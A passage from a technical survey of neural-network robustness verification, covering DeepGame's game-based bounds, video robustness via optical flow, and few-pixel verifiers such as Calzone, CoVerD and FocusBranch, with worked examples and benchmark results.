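is then zero. In the four-pixel example above, it is $0.8 - 0.3 - 0 = 0.5$ for $p$ and $r$, and 0 for $p$ and $q$. Joining the pairs with a nonzero difference gives {$p$, $r$} and {$q$, $s$}, the groups that make the score additive.

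This test takes far more computation than a saliency ranking. Trying ten values per pixel for each of the 306,936 pairs of pixels in an MNIST image takes about 30.7 million runs of the network. The test can also miss interactions. If the score is $1 - 1.5abc$ and all three pixels start at 0, every pair has a difference of zero, but changing all three to 1 lowers the score by 1.5.

Refaeli and colleagues mention several other ways to measure interaction, including Shapley interaction indices, which average the joint effect of inputs over many settings of the other inputs. This average can be close to zero even when two inputs interact strongly in a few settings, and a proof has to cover those settings too. They avoid this problem by building the permitted interactions into the model. A verifier bounds each interaction term separately, and a mixed-integer programme combines the bounds. The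 guarantee applies to the additive model, not to the ordinary network in which the researchers detected the interactions.

For an ordinary network, a verifier can determine directly which input features can vary together. Elsaleh and colleagues describe a procedure that does this to find small sufficient explanations, and they apply it to images of traffic signs. The procedure proposes a set of features, and the verifier checks whether the predicted class stays the same while all of them vary at once. If the class can change, at least one of those features must stay fixed.

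If the margin is $1 - 1.5ab$ and both features start at 0, the procedure can free $a$. When it next lets $a$ and $b$ vary together, it finds the error at (1, 1) and so keeps $b$ fixed. Checking each feature on a separate slice would have passed both.

The queries differ only in which features are fixed, so the verifier can reuse some of its work. A combination of neuron states that is impossible on one region is also impossible on any region inside it. But each query has to cover all the freed dimensions together, so the procedure loses the reduction in dimensions that made searching one feature at a time attractive.

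## Searching feature by feature as a game with an error bound

DLV shortens its search by varying each feature on a single slice, so it can miss errors that need changes in several features. DeepGame, the tool by Wu and colleagues, also picks a feature and then changes dimensions inside it, but it can return to any feature at any point, so one image can combine changes from several features. The method also includes a theorem about the images between the ones it checks.

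DeepGame measures robustness by the maximum safe radius of an image, which is the distance to the nearest misclassified image, rather than checking whether a fixed region is safe. It searches a ball of a chosen radius $d$ around the original image. If the ball contains no misclassified image, DeepGame returns a value just above $d$.

### Two players and a picture of a cat

Wu's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, describes the game in full. In each round, Player I picks a feature. Player II then picks one or more dimensions in that feature and raises or lowers each by a fixed step $\tau$, stopping at the highest or lowest permitted value. The game ends when the class changes or the image leaves the ball. The result is the distance between the final image and the original.

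Player II always tries to make this distance small. If Player I does too, the game is cooperative, and perfect play finds the nearest misclassified image that steps of $\tau$ can reach. If Player I tries to make the distance large, the game is competitive, and its value is called the feature robustness of the image.

Wu illustrates the difference with a photograph divided into four features, counting distance as the number of changed pixels.

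| Pixels that may change | Fewest changes that cause an error |
|---|---|
| Any pixels | 2 |
| Sky only | 3 |
| Cat only | 3 |
| Trees only | 4 |
| Grass only | 5 |

The maximum safe radius is 2. The feature robustness is 5, because Player I does best by choosing the grass. An attacker who can change four pixels cannot cause a misclassification if the changes are confined to the grass, but one who can change seven can cause a misclassification within any feature.

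Fewer than three changes within a single feature cannot cause an error, so the two-pixel error must involve changes to two features. Checking each feature separately would miss it.

In this simple version, Player I keeps the same feature for the whole game. In the general version, Player I can switch features every round. This option can't lower the value, since Player I can still choose the same feature every time.

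Feature robustness depends on how the image is divided. If we split the grass in two, causing an error by changing only one half still takes at least five changes, and may take more. Smaller features therefore tend to have higher values, so results from different partitions are not comparable. The values also can't be combined into a safe region for the whole image. Four changes to the grass alone can't cause an error, but they might if two pixels elsewhere change as well.

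### From the grid to the images in between

DeepGame runs the network only on the grid of images that steps of $\tau$ can reach from the original. To cover the images in between, it needs a limit on how fast the scores can change, called a Lipschitz constant. If $L_j$ is a Lipschitz constant for the score of class $j$, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes that score by at most $L_j r$.

The correct class's lead over class $j$ then changes by at most $(L_c + L_j)r$. Let $K$ be the largest of the sums $L_c + L_j$. For any grid image $g$ and any other image $x$,

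$$m(x) \ge m(g) - K \lVert x - g \rVert,$$

where $\lVert x - g \rVert$ is the distance between them. If $m(g) > Kr$, the network classifies every image within distance $r$ of $g$ correctly.

Every image differs from its nearest grid image by at most $\tau/2$ in each dimension. With $n$ dimensions, the Euclidean distance between them is at most

$$h = \sqrt{n \left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)^2} = \frac{\tau\sqrt{n}}{2}.$$

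This is half the diagonal of a grid cell. The table shows how it grows with the number of dimensions and compares it with two other ways of measuring distance.

| Distance measure | 784 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | $0.5\tau$ | $0.5\tau$ |
| Euclidean | $14\tau$ | about $194\tau$ |
| Sum of all changes (Manhattan) | $392\tau$ | $75{,}264\tau$ |

Suppose $K = 10$ and the smallest margin at any grid image is 0.7. Then $h$ must be below 0.07, which means a step below 0.005 for an MNIST image and below about 0.00036 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores values about 0.0039 apart, so the photograph needs a grid roughly 11 times finer than the file format. A grid that matched the file format would contain every stored image, so the argument matters mainly for inputs that can take values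 between the stored ones.

Let $r$ be the maximum safe radius and $r_\tau$ the distance to the nearest misclassified grid image. A misclassified grid image is a genuine error, so $r \le r_\tau$. For the other direction, take the nearest misclassified image of any kind. Some grid image lies within $h$ of it. If every correctly classified grid image has a margin above $Kh$, that grid image can't be one of them, so it is misclassified too. It is at most $r + h$ from the original, which gives

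$$r_\tau - h \le r \le r_\tau.$$

We can check this with the margin $1 - 1.5ab$ from the discussion of independence, where $a$ and $b$ start at 0 and can rise to 1. With steps of 0.5, the only misclassified grid point is (1, 1), about 1.41 from the start. Half the diagonal of a grid cell is about 0.35, so the true radius should lie between 1.06 and 1.41. The nearest error is at $a = b \approx 0.816$, about 1.15 from the start, which is within this range.

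### Where the condition on the grid fails

The bounds hold in this example even though the condition that guarantees them is not met. Since $K$ is about 2.12, the condition requires every correctly classified grid point to have a margin above 0.75, but the margin at (1, 0.5) is only 0.25.

A finer grid doesn't solve this problem for images. If the ball contains a misclassified grid image, a chain of steps leads to it from the original, and some correctly classified image on that chain is one step from a misclassified one. That step takes the margin to zero or below, so the margin before it was at most $K\tau$. With 784 dimensions and Euclidean distance, the condition requires a margin of more than $14K\tau$.

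The theorem in Wu's thesis requires essentially this condition at every grid image in the ball. For images, the condition therefore fails on any ball that contains a misclassified grid image. This leaves the two-sided bound unproved when the search has found an error and the user wants to know whether a closer one exists, which is when the bound would be most useful.

The argument can still prove that a smaller ball is safe. If the margin exceeds $Kh$ at every grid image within distance $D$ of the original, every image within $D - h$ is safe, because its nearest grid image is among those checked. As the grid becomes finer, the radius this method can prove safe approaches the true safe radius.

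Wu says the method's main limitation is that it needs a known Lipschitz constant. A constant larger than the smallest valid one also works, but it requires a finer grid. If the constant is ten times too large, the step must be ten times smaller, and a full grid over 784 dimensions has about $10^{784}$ times as many points.

Sampling can give a smaller but unreliable constant. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe CLEVER, which estimates the constant by sampling how steep the network is at many points. They note the objection that this yields only a statistical approximation. An estimate that is too low would make the safe radius too large.

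### Why the guarantee doesn't need independence

The cooperative game can reach every grid image in the ball. To reach (1, 1) in the example above, the players choose $a$ for two rounds and $b$ for two. The argument about the space between grid images uses only distances and Lipschitz constants, not features.

Like SafeCV's keypoints, the partition therefore affects only the order of the search. Even putting every pixel in one group would give the same maximum safe radius.

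The search must still cover combinations of changes, and Wu proves that the time needed to solve the game grows polynomially with $d/\tau$, the number of steps that fit into the radius, but exponentially with the number of dimensions. An MNIST image has up to 1,568 neighbours that differ by one step in one pixel, about 1.2 million that differ by one step in each of two pixels, and 640 million that differ by one step in each of three.

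### Bounding the value from above and below

A complete search is impossible at this size, so DeepGame computes an upper and a lower bound on the game's value and tightens them as long as the user allows. Both computations start from a tree whose root is the original image and whose branches are the players' possible moves.

The upper bound comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which DLV and SafeCV also use. In DeepGame, each iteration goes as follows:

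1. Follow the tree from the root to a leaf, favouring moves that have led to close errors but also trying moves with few visits.
2. Add the possible next moves below that leaf.
3. From each new position, play random moves until the class changes or the image leaves the ball.
4. Pass the resulting distance and image back up the tree, so that the root keeps the best image found.

In the cooperative game, the distance to any misclassified image is a valid upper bound on the maximum safe radius, even if the search stops early. Wu suggests stopping when the best distance hasn't improved for a set number of iterations, or at a time limit.

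For the lower bound in the cooperative game, DeepGame uses A*, an algorithm that always expands the most promising position next. It estimates the total distance to an error through an image $g$ as

$$\lVert g - x_0 \rVert + \frac{m(g)}{K}.$$

The first term is the distance already covered. The second is the shortest further distance at which an error is possible, because the margin can't fall faster than $K$ per unit of distance. With $K = 10$, an image at distance 0.2 with a margin of 0.5 has an estimate of 0.25. Another image at distance 0.1 with a margin of 2 has an estimate of 0.3, so A* expands the first image even though it is further from the original.

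At the original image, the second term is a proven safe radius by itself. With a margin of 0.7 and $K = 10$, no image within 0.07 can be misclassified, whichever pixels change. Computing this radius takes one run of the network and no grid. The search can prove a larger radius where the margin falls at a rate below $K$.

A* gives a valid lower bound only if its estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true distance. The sum above satisfies this for Manhattan distance, where changes to different pixels add up, but it can overestimate Euclidean distance. If one pixel changes by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the image is 0.5 from the original, but the changes sum to 0.7.

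DeepGame also raises the lower bound each time it has explored the tree to a given depth without finding an error. Wu justifies this by stating that all images at the same depth are equally far from the original. This is not true in Euclidean distance, where two steps in one pixel give a distance of $2\tau$ and one step in each of two pixels gives about $1.41\tau$. A sound bound has to use the smallest distance from the original to any unexplored image.

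The competitive game uses alpha-beta pruning, a standard method in chess programs, which skips moves that can no longer affect the result. Suppose the search has found that the grass in the cat photograph needs five pixel changes to cause an error. If it then finds an error in the sky that needs only three, it can skip the rest of the sky, because the grass is already a better choice for Player I.

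### How close the bounds come

For an MNIST image of a 4, Wu reports that after a few iterations the maximum safe radius had an upper bound of 2.84 and a lower bound of 0.012 in Euclidean distance. The upper bound was about 237 times the lower one.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 2.84 is roughly enough to turn eight black pixels white. A distance of 0.012 allows one pixel to change by three of the 255 steps between black and white, or nine pixels by one step each. The lower bound also applies only to images on the grid. Extending it to the images in between means subtracting $14\tau$, which leaves a positive radius only if $\tau$ is below about 0.00086.

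Each iteration for the upper bound typically took minutes. Iterations for the lower bound also took minutes at first, but could take hours once the tree had grown.

Wu and colleagues also increased the number of features that could change from two to ten while keeping the amount of computation fixed. The gap between the bounds widened as they added features. This is expected because the computation needed grows exponentially, with each added feature bringing more dimensions and more combinations with the features already in the search.

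The competitive game produced closer bounds on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, which Wu divided into ten features by saliency. The upper bound is the largest value among the ten features, so it falls only when the search finds a closer error in the feature that currently looks most robust. After the first iteration, feature 4 looked most robust, with an error at distance 2.38. The search then found a closer error there, so feature 8 looked most robust, at 1.94. After the third iteration, feature 9 did, at 1.75.

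The lower bound reached 0.48. So at distances above 1.75, every feature contains an error within that distance, while at 0.48 at least one feature is still robust. The bounds differ by a factor of about 3.6, far less than for the MNIST image. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the ship's lower bound covers only changes confined to features that Player I chooses. It doesn't show that all images within 0.48 are safe.

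### From images to videos

Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, applied the cooperative game to videos. Their features come from optical flow, a record of how far and in which direction each pixel appears to move between one frame and the next. If $f_x$, $f_y$ and $f_t$ are the rates at which brightness changes horizontally, vertically and over time, the motion $(u, v)$ at a pixel satisfies

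$$f_x u + f_y v + f_t = 0.$$

This follows from assuming that a moving point keeps its brightness. One equation can't determine two unknowns, so flow algorithms need further assumptions. Wu and Kwiatkowska used the Farnebäck algorithm, which gives a value for every pixel.

In the game for videos, Player I picks the optical flow between two neighbouring frames and Player II changes values within it. The method applies the altered flow to the original frames to produce a new video, then checks how the network classifies it. The method measures distance between flows rather than pixel values.

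The tests used UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips showing 101 human actions. The classifier combined VGG16, which processes one frame at a time, with a recurrent network that processes the sequence. It received one frame per second of video and had a test accuracy of 99.72%. In one example, almost invisible changes to the flow changed the classifier's label from long jump to floor gymnastics, with 86.10% confidence.

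A gradient-based search supplied the upper bounds and A* the lower ones.

| Video | Upper bound (20 iterations) | Lower bound | A* iterations | Upper bound divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 5,670.31 | 52.95 | 1,000 | 107 |
| Floor gymnastics | 2,100.45 | 146.61 | 1,500 | 14 |

At both upper bounds, the network classified the altered video as front crawl. Computing the gradient meant changing every pixel in turn, which took about 30 minutes per frame. In another test, on a hammer-throw video, the lower bound rose faster when fewer flows could change.

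The step from the grid to the continuous region is weaker here than for images, because the Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change when the video changes, but the grid consists of flows. A proof also needs a limit on how much the video can change when the flow changes. Wu and Kwiatkowska note that this relation depends on the flow algorithm and don't develop it further.

Their A* estimate also differs from the one for images. It adds the same constant to every position instead of the margin divided by $K$, so the search explores the closest videos first without using the network's scores as a guide.

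Two videos can have similar flows but different pixels. Wu and Kwiatkowska found that brightening a frame hardly affected its flow, which they present as an advantage because flow ignores changes that don't affect motion. But the classifier receives the frames rather than the flow. A brightened video can therefore be very close to the original in flow distance without being among the videos that the search produced.

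They tested brightness separately by raising all the values in a frame together and measuring the distance between the videos themselves. On the hammer-throw video, which has five frames, the lower bound was 387.97 for the first five iterations and 548.68 after ten. A frame has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, so raising each by one unit moves the video by $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 387.98, and doing the same to two frames moves it by about 548.69. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a bound of 548.68 therefore corresponds to brightening two frames by one unit each.

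The brightness search also has far fewer dimensions. Each frame can only become brighter or not, so five frames give five dimensions, even though more than 750,000 pixel values change. The result covers only uniform brightening, not other changes of the same size.

### Later work on the method

The thesis presents the image and video games as two tools, DeepGame and DeepVideo, and suggests further uses. Wu concedes that the lower-bound search often makes changes that look random and unrealistic, and proposes using changes that preserve what an image shows. The search can already handle changes in brightness and could handle an obstructed camera similarly. Flips and rotations would need an extension, because a rotated image seems very far from the original when the distance is measured pixel by pixel.

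Wu also proposes applying the approach to text, using word similarity instead of pixel distance. An attack might replace "excellent" with "terrific" and change the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. If each word has a finite list of replacements, the grid contains every allowed input, so the method doesn't need a Lipschitz constant to cover inputs between grid points. The number of combinations would still grow exponentially with the number of words that can change.

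In their survey, Huang and colleagues group DeepGame with DLV and DeepGO as methods that compute converging bounds. They write that these methods can handle networks with millions of hidden neurons, the size used in practice, while exact and approximate methods handle up to a few thousand.

DeepGO uses Lipschitz constants without a fixed grid. Suppose a single dimension varies, and the margins at two points a distance $w$ apart are $m_1$ and $m_2$. If the margin changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, it can't fall below

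$$\frac{m_1 + m_2 - Kw}{2}$$

between them. For margins of 0.6 and 0.4, a distance of 0.1 and $K = 5$, this lower limit is 0.25, so the whole interval is safe. If the limit is negative, evaluating another point inside the interval can raise it. This puts more evaluations where the margin is small, whereas a fixed grid uses the same spacing everywhere. For several dimensions, DeepGO searches exhaustively for the worst combination, and Huang and colleagues identify the number of dimensions to be changed as its main restriction.

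## Covering every small group of pixels without assuming independence

DeepGame doesn't need independent features, but it has to search combinations of changes to all the pixels in an image. If an attacker may change only a few pixels at once, a verifier can do better by dividing the region into boxes with few free dimensions, checking each box with an ordinary verifier, and combining the verdicts into a proof that holds for any network.

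### One box for every set of pixels

A few-pixel region, in which any $t$ pixels may take any permitted values, consists of one box for each set of $t$ pixels. Each box is a slice through the original image, like those DLV searches, but the sets overlap instead of partitioning the pixels into features. As in input splitting, the region is safe if every box is safe. The proof needs no assumption about how pixels interact, because any pixels that can change together do so in at least one box.

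An ordinary verifier can easily check a box with five free pixels, but there are too many such boxes to check one by one. A 28 by 28 image has 80 million sets of three pixels, 15.6 billion sets of four and about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of five. At a thousand boxes per second, checking every set of five would take 77 years.

### Blocks that cover many sets at once

If the network is safe while $k$ pixels vary together, it is also safe while any $t$ of them vary, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. A single proof for 50 pixels therefore covers all 2,118,760 sets of five pixels among them. A verifier can check larger sets, called blocks, instead of every set of $t$ pixels, as long as each set of $t$ pixels lies inside at least one block. If all the blocks have size $k$, they form a covering design.

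The Fano plane is a small example. It has seven points and seven blocks of three:

- {1, 2, 3}
- {1, 4, 5}
- {1, 6, 7}
- {2, 4, 6}
- {2, 5, 7}
- {3, 4, 7}
- {3, 5, 6}

Seven points form 21 pairs. Each block contains three pairs, and no pair appears twice, so the seven blocks cover all 21. Checking a seven-pixel image against an attacker who can change two pixels therefore takes seven checks instead of 21.

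A partition would leave most pairs unchecked. The groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7} contain only five of the 21 pairs. If pixels 2 and 7 interact as $a$ and $b$ do in the margin $1 - 1.5ab$, checking these groups separately misses the error that occurs only when both pixels change. Checking the blocks of the Fano plane exposes this error because pixels 2 and 7 are both in {2, 5, 7}. But the Fano plane guarantees coverage only for pairs. Pixels 1, 2 and 4 share no block, so an error that needs all three to change could go unnoticed. A proof for $t = 3$ requires a design that covers every triple.

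The table shows how quickly larger blocks reduce the work for $t = 5$ on a 28 by 28 image. The last column is the total number of sets of five pixels divided by the number of such sets in one block. Real designs need more blocks than this because some sets fall inside several blocks.

| Pixels per block | Sets of five inside one block | Blocks needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 trillion |
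| 10 | 252 | 9.7 billion |
| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2,118,760 | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 75,287,520 | 32,369 |

Larger blocks are harder to prove safe. The box for a block of 100 pixels includes images in which all 100 have changed, which an attacker limited to five pixels can't produce. The network may misclassify some of those images and still be robust to every five-pixel change. Failing to prove a block safe therefore doesn't show that the network misclassifies any image the attacker can produce.

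### Splitting the blocks that fail

The 2023 verifier Calzone balances the number of blocks against the chance of proving each one:

1. It samples blocks of many sizes and runs a fast bound-propagation verifier on their boxes, to estimate what share it can prove at each size and how long a check takes.
2. From these estimates, it chooses a starting size and, for each size, the smaller size to use when a block fails.
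3. It covers the image with blocks of the starting size and checks each one.
4. When a block fails, it covers that block's pixels with smaller blocks and checks those.
5. When a block of exactly $t$ pixels fails, it passes the box to a mixed-integer solver.

Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, explain that Calzone uses dynamic programming to pick the sizes with the lowest expected running time. In simplified form, let $c_k$ be the time for one check of a $k$-pixel block, $p_k$ the share of such blocks that pass, and $N(k, k')$ the number of $k'$-pixel blocks needed to cover one of them. The expected time for a block is then

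$$E(k) = c_k + (1 - p_k) \min_{k' < k} N(k, k')\, E(k').$$

For example, let $t = 2$ and suppose that every check takes one millisecond and that blocks of three always pass. If 60% of seven-pixel blocks pass, trying the whole block first and falling back on the Fano plane's seven blocks of three takes $1 + 0.4 \times 7 = 3.8$ milliseconds on average, compared with 7 for checking the blocks of three immediately. If only 10% pass, the average is 7.3 milliseconds, so skipping the larger block is faster.

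Poor estimates make Calzone slower but can't make a "safe" verdict false, since every set of $t$ pixels still ends up inside a block that a sound verifier has proved safe. Calzone is also complete, because the exact solver decides the smallest boxes. In tests up to $t = 5$, it usually finished within minutes, and the hardest cases took a few hours. A mixed-integer solver working on the whole few-pixel problem failed to scale even at $t = 3$.

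### Blocks of unequal size

Some of the coverings with the fewest blocks come from finite geometries such as the Fano plane, but these geometries exist only for particular numbers of points and block sizes, which rarely match an image. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduces CoVerD, a verifier that adapts such coverings by starting from a geometry with more points than the image has pixels and deleting the surplus points from every block.

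For an image of six pixels, we can delete point 7 from the Fano plane. The blocks become {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. They still cover all 15 pairs, because deleting point 7 doesn't separate any of the other points. Four blocks now have three pixels and three have two, so this is no longer a covering design in the strict sense. The proof still works because it requires only that every set of $t$ pixels lie in some block.

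CoVerD chooses among many candidate coverings. Building them all would take too much time and memory, so it predicts each candidate's mix of block sizes from formulas for the mean and variance. In the example, the mean is $3 \times 6/7 \approx 2.57$ pixels, whichever point we delete. CoVerD combines the predicted sizes with success rates and times from sampling, and picks the candidate with the lowest estimated verification time. It then generates blocks as it needs them rather than storing the whole covering, and applies the same kind of refinement as Calzone to blocks that fail.

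On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for $t = 4$ and 5.1 times as fast for $t = 5$.

### Subtracting only the largest drops

Calzone and CoVerD both verify boxes in which every pixel of a block can change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen match the attack more closely by letting any $t$ pixels in the block change, but no more.

Bound propagation produces a linear lower bound on each neuron's value. To turn this bound into a number, the verifier evaluates it at the original image and subtracts the most that changing the pixels can lower it. For a box, that amount is the sum of the largest drops each pixel can cause. If at most $t$ pixels can change, it is the sum of only the $t$ largest of those drops.

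Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate this with three inputs between −1 and 1, an original input of (−0.3, 0, 0.65) and $t = 2$. One neuron computes $2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$, which is 3.95 at the original input. Changing the three inputs can lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. The neuron's lower bound is therefore −12 over the box, where all three inputs can change, but −10.6 if only two can. Small differences like this at each neuron are enough to prove that the network's output is never negative. Box bounds put the output between −1 and 32, while the new bounds put it between 0.05 and 31.15.

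The bound for $t$ pixels improves more on the box bound when many pixels have similar effects. If each of 100 pixels can lower a formula's value by 0.05, the box bound subtracts 5, while the bound for $t = 5$ subtracts 0.25. For colour images, a pixel's drop is the sum of the drops from its three colour values.

These limits are exact for each linear formula. A linear function has the same minimum over a region as over the region's convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the hull of a few-pixel region consists of the images in the box that satisfy

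$$\sum_p \delta_p(x) \le t,$$

where $\delta_p(x)$ is the change in pixel $p$ as a fraction of the furthest it may move in that direction. Without the requirement that the image lie in the box, this condition describes a set whose volume is almost the same as the hull's when there are many pixels. Yet its bounds are much worse, because a single pixel can use up the whole allowance by moving $t$ times as far as permitted. In the example, the neuron's lower limit would fall to $3.95 - 2 \times 11.55 = -19.15$. In tests with $t$ above 4, even the ordinary box gave better results than this much smaller set.

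The improved bound is still too loose to verify most images without a covering. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the bound alone on eight networks with $t = 1$, allowing any single pixel to change. On five MNIST networks, it proved robustness for 94, 57, 43, 36 and 0 images, although each network was robust on 93 to 97. It proved none of the robust images for two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, or for one trained on CIFAR-10. The bounds are exact for the linear formulas, but those formulas only approximate the ReLUs.

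Inside CoVerD, the verifier applies the bound to blocks of at most 200 pixels, where it succeeds more often. CoVerD can then start with larger blocks and check fewer of them. On the benchmarks with the largest $t$ for each network, this made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on robust images, with a geometric mean of 3.16. CoVerD was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

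### Focus sets and levels

In all these methods, a block must contain every changed pixel. The methods work well only if the verifier can prove large blocks, since otherwise they need too many blocks. FocusBranch, the verifier that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2026, lets some of the changed pixels lie outside the block.

FocusBranch calls each subproblem a node and describes it by a focus set $S$ and a level $l$. The node contains all images in the few-pixel region that have at most $t - l$ changed pixels outside $S$. If exactly $t$ pixels change, at least $l$ of them are therefore in $S$.

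For example, suppose the image has eight pixels, with $t = 4$, $S = \{1, 3, 7, 8\}$ and $l = 2$. Changing pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 is allowed because only 5 and 6 are outside the focus set, but changing 2, 4, 5 and 7 is not allowed because 2, 4 and 5 are outside it.

A node at level $t$ allows no changes outside $S$, so it is the same as a block in CoVerD with the improved bound. The node at level 0 is the whole few-pixel region. Nodes at the levels in between offer another way to cover many sets with one proof. On an MNIST image with $t = 5$, the node with $S = \{1, 3\}$ and $l = 2$ allows changes to pixels 1 and 3 and any three others. Proving it safe covers all 79,396,460 sets of five pixels that include both 1 and 3, about as many as a block of 101 pixels covers.

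### Two ways to branch

FocusBranch starts with a node that contains the whole region, either the empty focus set at level 0 or the set of all pixels at any higher level. It computes a lower bound on the margin over the node. If the bound is positive, the node is finished. Otherwise, it branches using one of two rules.

Deng and colleagues call a node a super node when its focus set $S$ has more pixels than its level $l$. FocusBranch keeps the level the same and replaces $S$ with the blocks of a covering design, which are smaller focus sets chosen so that every group of $l$ pixels in $S$ appears together in at least one block. For $S = \{1, 3, 7, 8\}$ and $l = 2$, the three blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs, so the node has three children at level 2.

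**A node is concrete when its focus set $S$ has exactly as many pixels as its level $l$.** FocusBranch creates one child for each pixel outside $S$, adding that pixel to the focus set and raising the level by one. In the eight-pixel image, the node with $S = \{1, 3\}$ and $l = 2$ has six children at level 3, with focus sets {1, 3, 2}, {1, 3, 4} and so on.

Both rules preserve every image in the parent node. For an image in a super node, if at least $l$ of its changed pixels are in $S$, some block contains $l$ of them, leaving at most $t - l$ outside that block. If fewer than $l$ are in $S$, one block contains them all, so the number of changed pixels outside the focus set doesn't increase. For an image in a concrete node, adding a changed pixel to the focus set reduces the number outside by one, as the higher level requires. If no changed pixel lies outside $S$, the image belongs to every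 child. The children contain no images from outside the parent, so their union is the parent.

Once a concrete node reaches level $t$, its focus set contains all $t$ pixels that may change, and FocusBranch can't branch any further. If the bound still fails, FocusBranch sends the node to a mixed-integer solver.

Overlap between concrete nodes saves work. The three-pixel focus set {1, 3, 5} can come from {1, 3}, {1, 5} or {3, 5}. If any of those level-2 nodes is safe, so is the level-3 node, and FocusBranch drops it without a check. It keeps only the triples whose three pairs all failed.

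FocusBranch first samples nodes at every level to estimate success rates and times, as Calzone does for block sizes. It then starts at the level with the lowest predicted total time.

### The bound for a node

To bound a linear formula $g$ over a node, FocusBranch doesn't need to list the permitted sets of pixels. Let $D_p$ be the largest drop that pixel $p$ can cause in $g$. Let $P$ contain the $l$ pixels in $S$ with the largest drops, and let $Q$ contain the $t - l$ pixels with the largest drops among all pixels not in $P$, whether or not they are in $S$. The minimum over the node is

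$$g(x_0) - \sum_{p \in P} D_p - \sum_{p \in Q} D_p.$$

Deng and colleagues prove this by starting with any permitted set of $t$ pixels and swapping pixels. If the set is missing a pixel of $P$, that pixel can replace another pixel of $S$ whose drop is no larger, and the set stays within the node. Once the set contains all of $P$, it already has $l$ pixels in $S$, so the remaining places can go to any pixels, and those in $Q$ have the largest drops.

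Suppose the formula equals 2.5 at the original image and the eight pixels have the following drops.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the focus set | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Largest drop | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With $t = 4$ and no other restriction, an attacker would change pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6, which lowers the formula's value by 2.8 to −0.3. The node with $l = 2$ requires two of the four pixels to come from the focus set, so the worst choice is pixels 1 and 7 with 2 and 4. Changing these lowers the value by 2.2 to 0.3, so the node is safe if $g$ is a lower bound on the margin.

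FocusBranch uses this calculation for every layer, not only for the margin. Tighter limits on earlier neurons also allow closer approximations of their ReLUs, so branching usually improves the bound at the output.

### Soundness and completeness

Deng and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that if the mixed-integer solver is sound, the network is robust to every change of at most $t$ pixels in any image that FocusBranch reports as verified. The second is that if the solver is also complete and the network is robust to all such changes to an image, FocusBranch eventually reports that image as verified. Neither theorem assumes anything about how pixels interact.

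The search is sound because, as shown above, the node bounds are valid and the children of a node cover it. Completeness also requires the search to end. Each step either shrinks the focus set or raises the level, so a chain of branches starting from all $n$ pixels at level $l$ has at most $(t - l) + (n - l)$ steps. The number of nodes can still be enormous, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an answer within a practical time.

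A sound method can also be implemented incorrectly. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a library that computes few-pixel bounds without branching, reported some images as verified even though other tools had found adversarial examples for them. Its code assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1, but some of the test networks take rescaled inputs outside that range. The researchers left auto_LiRPA's results out of their comparison.

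### Results on 13 networks

Deng and colleagues tested six fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, and seven convolutional ones. For 11 of the 13, they used 100 MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images per network and tried $t$ from 3 to 6. The largest MNIST network and the only CIFAR-10 network were harder, so they tested each on ten images and only at $t = 3$.

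They report success rates among candidates. For a given $t$, a combination of network and image is a candidate if the network classifies the image correctly and no tool has found an adversarial example that changes at most $t$ pixels. They searched for such examples with an attack called σ-zero and also used any that the verifiers had found. At $t = 5$, 740 of the 1,100 combinations were candidates. The strongest competing tool was CoVerD with Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bound.

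| Networks, $t = 5$ | Candidates | FocusBranch | CoVerD with the improved bound | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (6) | 421 | 367 (87.2%) | 179 (42.5%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Convolutional (5) | 319 | 274 (85.9%) | 196 (61.4%) | 99 (31.0%) |

Each tool had 30 minutes per image. FocusBranch took 75 seconds on average for the fully connected instances it verified and 151 seconds for the convolutional ones. It verified 641 instances, or 86.6% of the candidates and 58.3% of all 1,100. The 99 undecided candidates may include some with adversarial examples that no tool has found, so the verifier's success rate on robust images could be higher than 86.6%.

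Across all values of $t$, FocusBranch called the exact solver for only 206 (7.4%) of the 2,799 instances it verified. A mixed-integer solver working alone verified 1,245 instances, all on fully connected networks. FocusBranch verified 1,599 on those networks.

FocusBranch's large lead on convolutional networks in the main test comes mostly from processing many nodes as one batch on a graphics processor, which CoVerD can't do. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison on a single processor without batching, mostly at $t = 5$ and 6. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still verified 292 instances to CoVerD's 197, and it was 5.5 times as fast on the instances both tools verified. On convolutional networks, it verified 140 to CoVerD's 155 and was only 1.1 times as fast.

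Levels help less in convolutional networks because many neurons depend on only a small patch of the image. If a node allows even one change outside its focus set, then in each neuron's bound that change can fall on the most damaging pixel in the neuron's patch. FocusBranch therefore almost always starts at level $t$ on these networks, where it uses the same subproblems as CoVerD with the improved bound.

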